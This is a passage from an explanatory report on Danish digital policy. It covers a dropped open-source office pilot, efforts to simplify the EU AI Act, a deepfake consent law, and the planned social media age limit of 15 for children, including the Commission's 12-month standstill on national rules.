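The volunteers soon had problems. Collabora lacked Georgia, the font their templates used, and after the supplier, the Danish company cBrain, added it, random letters turned bold. Some files from the Finance Ministry opened blank. By September one tester wrote that she was going grey from the time she spent fixing text styles. cBrain considered such faults normal in a pilot, and Collabora says its engineers fixed the problems testers reported.

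Even if the bugs were fixed, one small ministry would still find it hard to leave Word on its own, because it constantly exchanges documents with other authorities. As long as they use Word, the ministry's software must reproduce Word's formatting almost perfectly.

The testers were due to evaluate the software at a workshop in October 2025. An internal memo listed four possible outcomes, from full adoption to a finding that Collabora was not mature enough. Instead the test continued into 2026 and stopped without the planned evaluation. The ministry no longer uses Collabora and has no plans to resume. The public learned of this only in October 2026, when Computerworld's *Digitaliseringsministeriet har i al stilhed droppet stort anlagt forsøg med open source-alternativ* (2026) and other Danish media reported that the ministry had quietly dropped the project.

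*Denmark's Collabora Pilot Was Never The Microsoft Replacement* (Rudra, 2026) reported two explanations for the end of the test. The ministry's press officer blamed the calling of the election in February. Collabora blamed the merger in June, which it said left the pilot without a home. Egelund said on the radio on 27 October that she knew little about it and that the decision dated from her predecessor's time. A party colleague, evidently Stage, rejected that explanation, according to B.T.'s *Partikollega afviser ministers forklaring om droppet Microsoft-alternativ* (2026).

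The timing counts against Egelund, who was already acting minister when Frederiksen called the election. The pilot ended while Egelund was in charge, whether the cause was the election or the merger.

In another, longer test, fewer than ten employees at the Danish Road Safety Authority have worked since December 2025 on open-source computers from Statens IT, the state's IT agency. Statens IT serves 166 organisations, and TechSpot reports that all of them should be able to order such a computer after a new version arrives in February 2027.

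### "No sacred cows"

In July 2025, the month Denmark took over the EU presidency, Stage called for a broad simplification of EU digital law. The European Commission was preparing a simplification package, the digital omnibus, and had not yet decided how much it would cover. Stage wanted it to include both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, and said there were "no sacred cows" in an interview with Kroet for *EU should simplify its AI Act and digital rulebook, says Danish minister*.

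Stage wanted clearer interpretations and fewer reporting demands, so that companies would not spend large sums on unnecessary work. More than 40 European companies, including Philips and the French AI developer Mistral, had just asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The US government was also criticising the rules, but Stage denied that this had influenced her. She argued that Europe had to simplify "for our own sake" if it wanted to lead in any technology.

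By October her priorities were narrower. MLex's *GDPR, AI Act top priorities for Danish minister in EU simplification push* reported that she wanted the package to make the GDPR and the AI Act more coherent and easier to apply across member states.

Bjerre had not found the AI Act too far-reaching, but Stage's concern about costs was in line with Denmark's old negotiating mandate. Her timing is harder to defend, because most of the act did not yet apply in July 2025 and there was little experience to show which requirements were unnecessary. But companies must prepare before the rules apply, and unclear rules cost them money from the start.

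The Commission presented its proposal on 19 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. It would delay the requirements for high-risk systems in the act's list of sensitive uses, which had been due to apply from August 2026, as CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* explained. Denmark had six weeks of its presidency left, too little time to get the member states to agree. They settled their position on 13 March 2026, during the Cypriot presidency. They wanted the requirements to apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and from August 2028 for AI built into other products, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU Council Streamlines AI Act with Digital Omnibus While Ireland Accelerates Implementation*.

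The European Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 7 May. According to the employers' organisation Dansk Industri, it postponed the high-risk requirements to 2027 and 2028, reduced overlaps with other laws and simplified some duties for smaller companies. It also added bans on sexually explicit and intimate AI-generated content made without consent. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported that formal approval followed in the summer. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gave 27 July 2026 as the date of entry into force, less than a week before the original deadline for high-risk systems.

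### Does simplification weaken protection?

Critics in civil society warned that the delay could substantially weaken AI governance, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU's Digital Omnibus Threatens to Push AI Act Compliance Past August 2026*. The Danish AI strategy's examples of high-risk uses include recruitment and admission to education. The act's high-risk requirements will not protect people whom such systems assess in 2026 or most of 2027. The GDPR and anti-discrimination laws still protect them, but they mostly help after something has gone wrong.

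Stage argued in July 2025 that removing needless reports and clarifying rules saves money without lowering standards. This is reasonable when the change is to a form or a duplicate report, but it does not justify postponing all the high-risk requirements, including the useful ones. A better defence of the delay is that the technical standards meant to guide companies were late, so many of them would have had to guess what the law required.

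In the week of the interview, Stage told the European Parliament that protecting minors online was Denmark's top priority, and she wanted to make age verification mandatory on social media. This also seems to conflict with her wish for lighter rules, but a government can reduce paperwork for a small software company and still be strict with the largest platforms, which have far more resources and affect far more people. She said that everyone operating in Europe had to follow European rules.

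Cutting paperwork while enforcing the rules strictly is harder under the DSA, because the Commission uses much of that paperwork, including the largest platforms' risk assessments and reports, to build cases against them. Stage did not name any DSA duty she wanted to remove. Her priorities in October, the AI Act and the GDPR, were easier to reconcile with her demands on the platforms.

### The deepfake agreement

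Denmark meanwhile planned to use copyright law to protect people against deepfakes. Culture minister Jakob Engel-Schmidt reached an agreement on this with the three government parties and six others on 26 June 2025. Kulturministeriet's *Værn mod deling af digitale efterligninger af personlige kendetegn* (2025) describes a protection for everyone against others sharing realistic digital imitations of their appearance, voice or other personal characteristics without consent. Performing artists would get a separate protection against imitations of their performances.

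The plan mainly aims to get deepfakes removed. The new right would make unauthorised deepfakes illegal, so the DSA's rules on illegal content would apply to them. People who share one might have to pay compensation but would not face fines or prison. A platform that ignored a notification could be fined. The plan relied on the law Stage was responsible for and on the Danish supervisor in her area, though her ministry did not lead the work.

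The agreement largely met Bjerre's demand for consent from the spring of 2024, but it makes an exception for satire. The Danish People's Party had defended its video of Frederiksen as satire, so a court might have to decide whether a similar video was satire or an illegal imitation. The protection would also apply only in Denmark, since platforms could leave the content visible to users in other countries.

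By July 2025 the parties had only agreed to propose the bill, though Kroet reported that month that Denmark had adopted it. The Culture Ministry planned to introduce it in the winter of 2025/26, after notifying the Commission. That left little time to pass it before the March 2026 election, and under the Danish constitution a bill lapses if the Folketing has not passed it by an election.

### Egelund's AI policy since June 2026

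Egelund has kept Stage's main aims but is prepared to spend much more on computing power. Denmark has offered up to DKK 750 million over five years towards one of seven planned European "AI gigafactories", large computing centres for training advanced AI, according to Computerworld's *Christina Egelund åbner for AI-gigafabrikker på dansk jord* (2026). That is more than five times the cost of the 2024 strategy. In August she told a business audience that the investment would be expensive but that not making it could cost more, according to Computerworld's *Digitaliseringsminister Christina Egelunds AI-visioner for Danmark* (2026). She also wanted the public sector to adopt AI faster and thought it had perhaps been too cautious. Nine days earlier, the parliamentary ombudsman, Folketingets Ombudsmand (2026), had asked her ministry to explain the organisation, timetable and status of its large-scale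 AI projects.

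## Children online: from data consent to an age limit of 15, 2023 to 2026

The age limit of 15 grew out of two more modest plans from June 2023, when the tech expert group had just delivered its first recommendations. According to Digitaliseringsministeriet's *En tryg barndom i en digital virkelighed*, the group wanted to raise the age of data consent from 13 to 16 and wanted effective age verification that protected users' privacy. The government took up both ideas. In *Svar på spørgsmål stillet af Karina Lorentzen Dehnhardt (SF)*, Bjerre (2023) promised a bill to raise the age of data consent but did not specify the new age.

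### The two bills of 2023

Bjerre was cautious about the second bill, on age verification. In Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Svar på spørgsmål fra Alexander Ryle (LA)* (2023), she told a Liberal Alliance member that the bill should limit children to services with content suited to their age, but that other countries had found such rules hard to enforce and the government needed to look into how to do it.

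The firmer passages in that answer came from the business minister, Morten Bødskov, whom Bjerre quoted. He wrote that platforms would have to introduce age verification that the authorities considered effective, and that telecom companies could block platforms that did not comply. He cited Germany and France as models. In 2023, the government wanted platforms to enforce the age limits they had set themselves. Bødskov wrote that it did not intend to change these limits as long as the platforms followed the rules, including those on parental consent to data collection.

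In a second answer to Ryle, *Svar på spørgsmål fra Alexander Ryle (LA)*, Bjerre (2023) mentioned two ways to check ages. The expert group had suggested that the EU require age confirmation when users download apps or games from an app store. The EU was also preparing a digital identity wallet, an app for storing official proof of identity, which might be able to confirm a person's age.

By 1 November 2023, when the digital committee questioned both ministers, the Commission had objected to France's age verification law. Bjerre said in her speaking notes that the government had learned more from this about the constraints it worked under. She thought children were largely left to themselves online, and that the limits that protect them in the physical world should apply there too. But some methods of age verification would let companies or the state monitor what citizens do online, and she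 did not want to solve one problem by creating a bigger one. She knew of no quick fix and warned against rushing.

Denmark then shelved the bill for the EU law reasons described earlier. The bill would have given Denmark the power to have telecom companies block a platform, the only measure either minister proposed that would have worked without help from the platforms or the Commission.

### Why the higher age of data consent changed little

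Justice minister Peter Hummelgaard introduced the other bill on 14 November 2023. It passed, and the age of data consent rose from 13 to 15 on 1 January 2024 (Justitsministeriet, 2024). The government chose 15 rather than 16 to match other Danish age limits, such as those for criminal responsibility and sexual consent.

In January and April 2024, Børns Vilkår, a Danish children's rights organisation, reported Meta, TikTok and Snap to the data protection authority for still letting 13-year-olds create profiles without their parents' consent. The companies did not think the new rule applied to them.

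In May, Hummelgaard had to explain to the digital committee why the new age limit for data consent does not necessarily stop children under 15 from creating profiles on online platforms. According to Justitsministeriet's *Udkast til tale* (2024), the GDPR gives six possible grounds for processing ordinary personal data, including consent and necessity for a contract with the user. The age limit matters only when a company relies on consent, and many platforms treat creating a profile as a contract. Hummelgaard conceded that the difference between saying yes to a contract and saying yes to data processing "may sound strange".

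In October 2023 the European Data Protection Board, where the national data protection authorities cooperate, decided that Meta could not use the contract argument to justify processing data for behavioural advertising. But Hummelgaard noted that the decision did not directly concern the creation of profiles.

He said the government had never presented the change as a complete solution. Its stated purpose was to make children and parents think harder about handing over data. He wanted to go further and suggested a national ban on social media companies making contracts with children under, for example, 15 without parental consent. Eighteen months later, the government agreed on a very similar measure.

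### A new opening in the Digital Services Act

In July 2025 Stage got an opportunity that Bjerre had lacked, when the Commission published guidelines on how platforms should protect minors under the DSA. Under the guidelines, age verification is appropriate where a member state has set a minimum age for a type of social media. In August, in Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Svar på spørgsmål fra Dina Raabjerg (KF)* (2025), Stage welcomed the fact that member states could now have age limits enforced for both social media and pornography. Her ministry was examining what national limits would involve.

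The guidelines suggested a way around the problem that had stopped the 2023 bill. Denmark would set an age limit in its own law without ordering any platform to check ages. Under the guidelines, a platform should then verify ages to meet its existing DSA duty to keep children safe. If one of the largest platforms refused, the Commission could fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

This plan has two weaknesses. The guidelines are not binding law, so a platform could challenge the Commission's reading of the DSA in court. Denmark would also depend on the Commission to enforce the limit against the platforms that Danish children use most.

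The Commission also presented a prototype of an age verification app in July 2025, and Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain agreed to test it. A user proves their age to the app, for instance with a national electronic ID. The app can then confirm to a website that the user is above a certain age, without sharing their name or date of birth. This addresses much of Bjerre's worry about surveillance, but only if the issuer of the proof cannot see where people use it.

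Meta campaigned in Europe for a rule requiring app stores, which Apple and Google run, to verify ages and ask parents for approval. Stage, however, held the platforms responsible. Keaten (2025) reported in *Denmark to ban social media for anyone under 15 years old* that she said the technology giants had "an absurd amount of money" but were unwilling to invest it in children's safety. She acknowledged that Denmark could not force them to use its app, but said it could make them verify ages properly by some method.

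Her argument about money is convincing in Meta's case, but the question of who is best placed to check children's ages remains open. Meta's proposal resembled the Danish expert group's 2023 proposal and would let a family prove a child's age once instead of separately for every app. But children can also open social media in a web browser, where an app store cannot stop them.

### The Jutland Declaration

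Stage used the EU presidency to seek support from other governments. On 10 October 2025 she hosted ministers in Horsens, in Jutland, where they adopted the Jutland Declaration. They called for effective age verification that protects privacy, and for action against addictive and manipulative design. They also supported examining a common European minimum age for social media.

Twenty-five of the 27 EU member states signed the declaration, as did Norway and Iceland. Belgium and Estonia did not, and Estonia preferred teaching children how to use digital services over barring them. The declaration has no legal force and its signatories did not commit to a particular age limit, which probably made it easier to sign. But it showed the Commission that nearly all EU governments wanted action from it.

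### The agreement of November 2025

Three days before the Horsens meeting, Frederiksen had told the Folketing that the government wanted to ban social media for children under 15. On 7 November Stage presented an agreement on the ban between the three governing parties and two opposition parties, which together had a majority. Parents would be able to let their children use social media from age 13, though The Independent reported that they could do so only after a specific assessment.

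According to the ministry's statement, as quoted by DW, children under 15 should not, as a starting point, have access to platforms that might expose them to "harmful content or harmful features". The ministry did not name any platforms or say how it would enforce the ban. The parties also agreed to set aside DKK 160 million for 14 initiatives to protect children online and improve their digital lives.

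Some services are hard to classify under this criterion. Many school classes have their group chats on Snapchat, for example, but it also has an endless feed of short videos chosen by an algorithm. WhatsApp mainly carries messages between people who know each other, but some unpleasant content reaches children that way too.

### Where the 94 per cent comes from

Stage's best-known argument for the limit was her statement, reported by The Independent, that 94% of Danish children under 13, and more than half of those under 10, had a social media profile. Taken literally, these age groups include toddlers.

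The figure comes from Børns Vilkår's *Børns liv med sociale medier* (2024), a survey of 2,153 children in the fourth and seventh grades. The organisation asked them how old they were when they first got a social media profile, excluding YouTube because people can watch it without one. Of the 889 seventh-graders who could remember, 94% had got their first profile before they turned 13. Stage had correctly attributed the figure to seventh-graders in her written answer in August 2025, which cited the survey.

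The survey still supports her main point, because the share would be about 83% even if none of the 122 seventh-graders who took part but were left out of the calculation had a profile before 13. The children could also choose WhatsApp and the gaming service Steam as social media they used, so some of the early profiles may be on services that a Danish age limit would not cover.

The claim about children under 10 is weaker. Across the two grades, 48% had a profile before their tenth birthday. The share exceeds half only among fourth-graders, at 56%, compared with 39% of seventh-graders. Børns Vilkår takes the difference as a sign that children are starting earlier. That may be right, but seventh-graders had to remember further back, and some may have forgotten a profile they had at eight or nine.

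### Would children get around the limit?

Many platforms already have an age limit of 13, but the survey shows that it has little effect. "There is an age limit, but nobody keeps to it," a seventh-grader called Klara told Børns Vilkår. Other seventh-graders said in a group interview that children only have to enter an earlier year of birth. Platforms do delete some underage users, but a blocked child can make a new profile. A girl called Ronja said platforms had blocked her several times.

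Real age verification would stop children from lying about their year of birth, but not from borrowing an older sibling's account or using software that hides which country they are in. B.T.'s *Von der Leyen* (2026) reports that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen has conceded that children can get around age limits.

Egelund replied that the limit does not have to stop everyone. She told the newspaper Politiken that it will end some use but should also change norms so that children start later, according to B.T.'s *Regeringen sender lovforslag om aldersgrænse på sociale platforme i høring* (2026).

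Kristian and Lau, two fourth-graders in the survey, were not on Snapchat, where their class had a group chat. When the others used the chat to arrange to meet in town after school, nobody told the two boys, so they went home. Parents who say no to Snapchat therefore also cut their child off from part of the class, unless other parents do the same. A common age limit could solve this if most families followed it, but if many did not, the children who obeyed would be left out as Kristian and Lau were.

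### Is a limit the right remedy?

There is good evidence that children see upsetting things online. In the survey, 62% of seventh-graders and 34% of fourth-graders had seen content that worried them or made them uncomfortable. It is much less clear how far an age limit would help. When the Danish parties made their agreement, no country had yet enforced a comparable ban. Australia began enforcing its limit of 16 a month later, and AP's *Following Australia's lead, Denmark plans to ban social media for children* describes it as the first in the world.

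Some critics want to change the platforms instead. Forbrukerrådet (2025), the Norwegian Consumer Council, supports age limits in principle but told the Norwegian government, which planned a similar limit, that other measures would protect children better. It wanted to ban surveillance-based advertising, remove addictive features and strictly enforce privacy and marketing law. These measures would also protect people aged 15 and over, who would still have access to the same feeds under an age limit.

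Experts at a Danish hearing in September 2025 also offered alternatives. One proposal in Digitalt Kompas' *Bilag til Anbefalinger fra den nationale høring den 29. september 2025* (2025) was that politicians should focus more on enforcing existing law and less on finding new law. But enforcement takes time. The DSA had applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. *Mindreårige på sosiale medier* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commission reached a preliminary finding only in April 2026 that Meta was breaking the DSA by doing too little to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram.

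Stage answered that children should not be on the platforms at all as long as the platforms are unsafe. She could pursue both an age limit and safer design. But her argument implies that a platform that became safe for children should be able to admit them, and a fixed limit of 15 would give companies little reason to make their platforms safe for younger children.

### What children would lose

Children also have rights to information, to contact with others and to a say in matters that affect them. Red Barnet, the Danish branch of Save the Children, supported the higher age of data consent in 2023. But it stressed in *Vedr. høring over udkast til forslag til lov om ændring af databeskyttelsesloven* (2023) that it did not want to keep children from the positive sides of social media.

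In the survey, 74% of seventh-graders said contact with friends was among the best things about social media, and nearly half of all the children mentioned learning new things. One fourth-grader watched videos about archaeologists. A seventh-grader called Elias watched videos from Somalia because he wanted to know what it was like there and did not expect ever to go.

Bjerre and von der Leyen both answered such concerns by pointing to age limits that protect children offline. Von der Leyen mentioned driving licences and alcohol. The comparison justifies having some limit, but social media, unlike driving or drinking, is how 13-year-olds keep in touch with their friends. The parental exception in the November agreement partly addressed this concern by letting families decide for themselves from the age of 13.

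To keep out children under 15, a platform would have to check the age of all its users, so adults would also have to prove their age at least once. How much personal information they gave away would depend on the method. An app that only confirms a user's age reveals little, but Denmark cannot require platforms to use it, so some may ask for a photo of a passport or a face scan.

### The 2026 draft and the Commission's proposal

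In December 2025 AP reported that the Danish plan could become law as early as mid-2026. The election in March and the change of government in June came first, and the new government did not publish a draft bill until 7 September. It planned to introduce the bill in the Folketing in early 2027 and have it take effect on 1 July. Venstre and the Conservatives supported the plan, which no longer included the parental exception, so no child under 15 would have access.

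The legal basis was already weaker than Stage had hoped. In July France's parliament had agreed on a limit of 15. Meineck (2026), in *EU-Kommission bremst Macron*, reported that the Commission stressed in response that individual member states could not currently oblige platforms such as TikTok to check ages. Denmark planned to rely on the DSA to avoid this objection, but doing so made it more dependent on the Commission's goodwill.

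On 17 September, ten days after Denmark published its draft, the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act. It would bar children under 13 from having accounts and limit those from 13 up to 15 to "mini accounts", which their parents would create and control. Smalley (2026) reported in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* that platforms would have to limit the social contacts on these accounts and cap their use at an hour a day.

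| | Danish agreement, November 2025 | Danish draft, September 2026 | Commission proposal, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | No access | No access | No accounts, but child-friendly videos through a tool that parents control |
| 13 and 14 | Access if parents consent | No access | Mini accounts that parents control |
| From 15 | Access | Access | Own account |

The Commission's proposal is thus closer to what Stage agreed in 2025 than to what Egelund published in 2026. It also covers platform design, as critics of age limits had asked, and would require companies to prove that their design is safe for children. Rasmus Kjeldahl, the director of Børns Vilkår, called many of the proposal's measures good and ambitious in B.T.'s *Børns vilkår* (2026), but expected the technology industry to fight them.

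### Twelve months on hold

On 29 October the Commission stopped the national plans. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said any national drafts "overlapping with the future harmonized rules" would have to wait 12 months, as quoted by the digital rights advocate Penfrat (2026). The Commission can require such a wait when it has proposed rules on the same subject.

The immediate cause was Austria's plan to ban social media for children under 14, according to ДУМА's *ЕС отлага с година националните забрани за социални мрежи за деца* (2026). The Commission feared that different national limits would place contradictory demands on the companies and make them harder to supervise. According to Curierul Național's *DSA* (2026), the Commission aimed to avoid a fragmented internal market and ensure that the rules protecting children are enforced effectively.

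Egelund said she was disappointed and could not understand the decision. In B.T.'s *Minister vil udfordre EU-stop for dansk aldersgrænse på sociale platforme* (2026), she called it unreasonable of the Commission to create "a vacuum" that left children less protected than they could have been. Member states had already waited a year since 25 of them called for action in the Jutland Declaration. She supported common rules and was ready to repeal the Danish law once they applied, but wanted countries to be free to act until then. She planned to raise this with the Commission and the other governments it was holding back.

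Her offer to repeal the law answers part of the Commission's objection, because any differences between countries would be temporary. The platforms would still have to build a system that shut out all Danish 13- and 14-year-olds, then rebuild it a few years later to let that age group in with mini accounts. The two sets of rules would have been easier to combine if the government had kept the parental exception.

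Christel Schaldemose, a Danish Social Democrat who was the European Parliament's chief negotiator on the DSA, thought the Danish limit might now be three years away. That is much longer than the Commission's 12 months, but plausible if Denmark waits for the EU rules, which the Parliament and member states have yet to negotiate and companies must then put into practice.

In early November Egelund would not say whether she still expected the Danish limit to apply from 1 July 2027. That date looks unrealistic unless the Commission makes an exception, because a 12-month period starting from either the September draft or the October announcement would end after it. If Schaldemose is right, the limit will come in late 2029. By then, every child who was 11 or older at the time of Stage's agreement will have turned 15.
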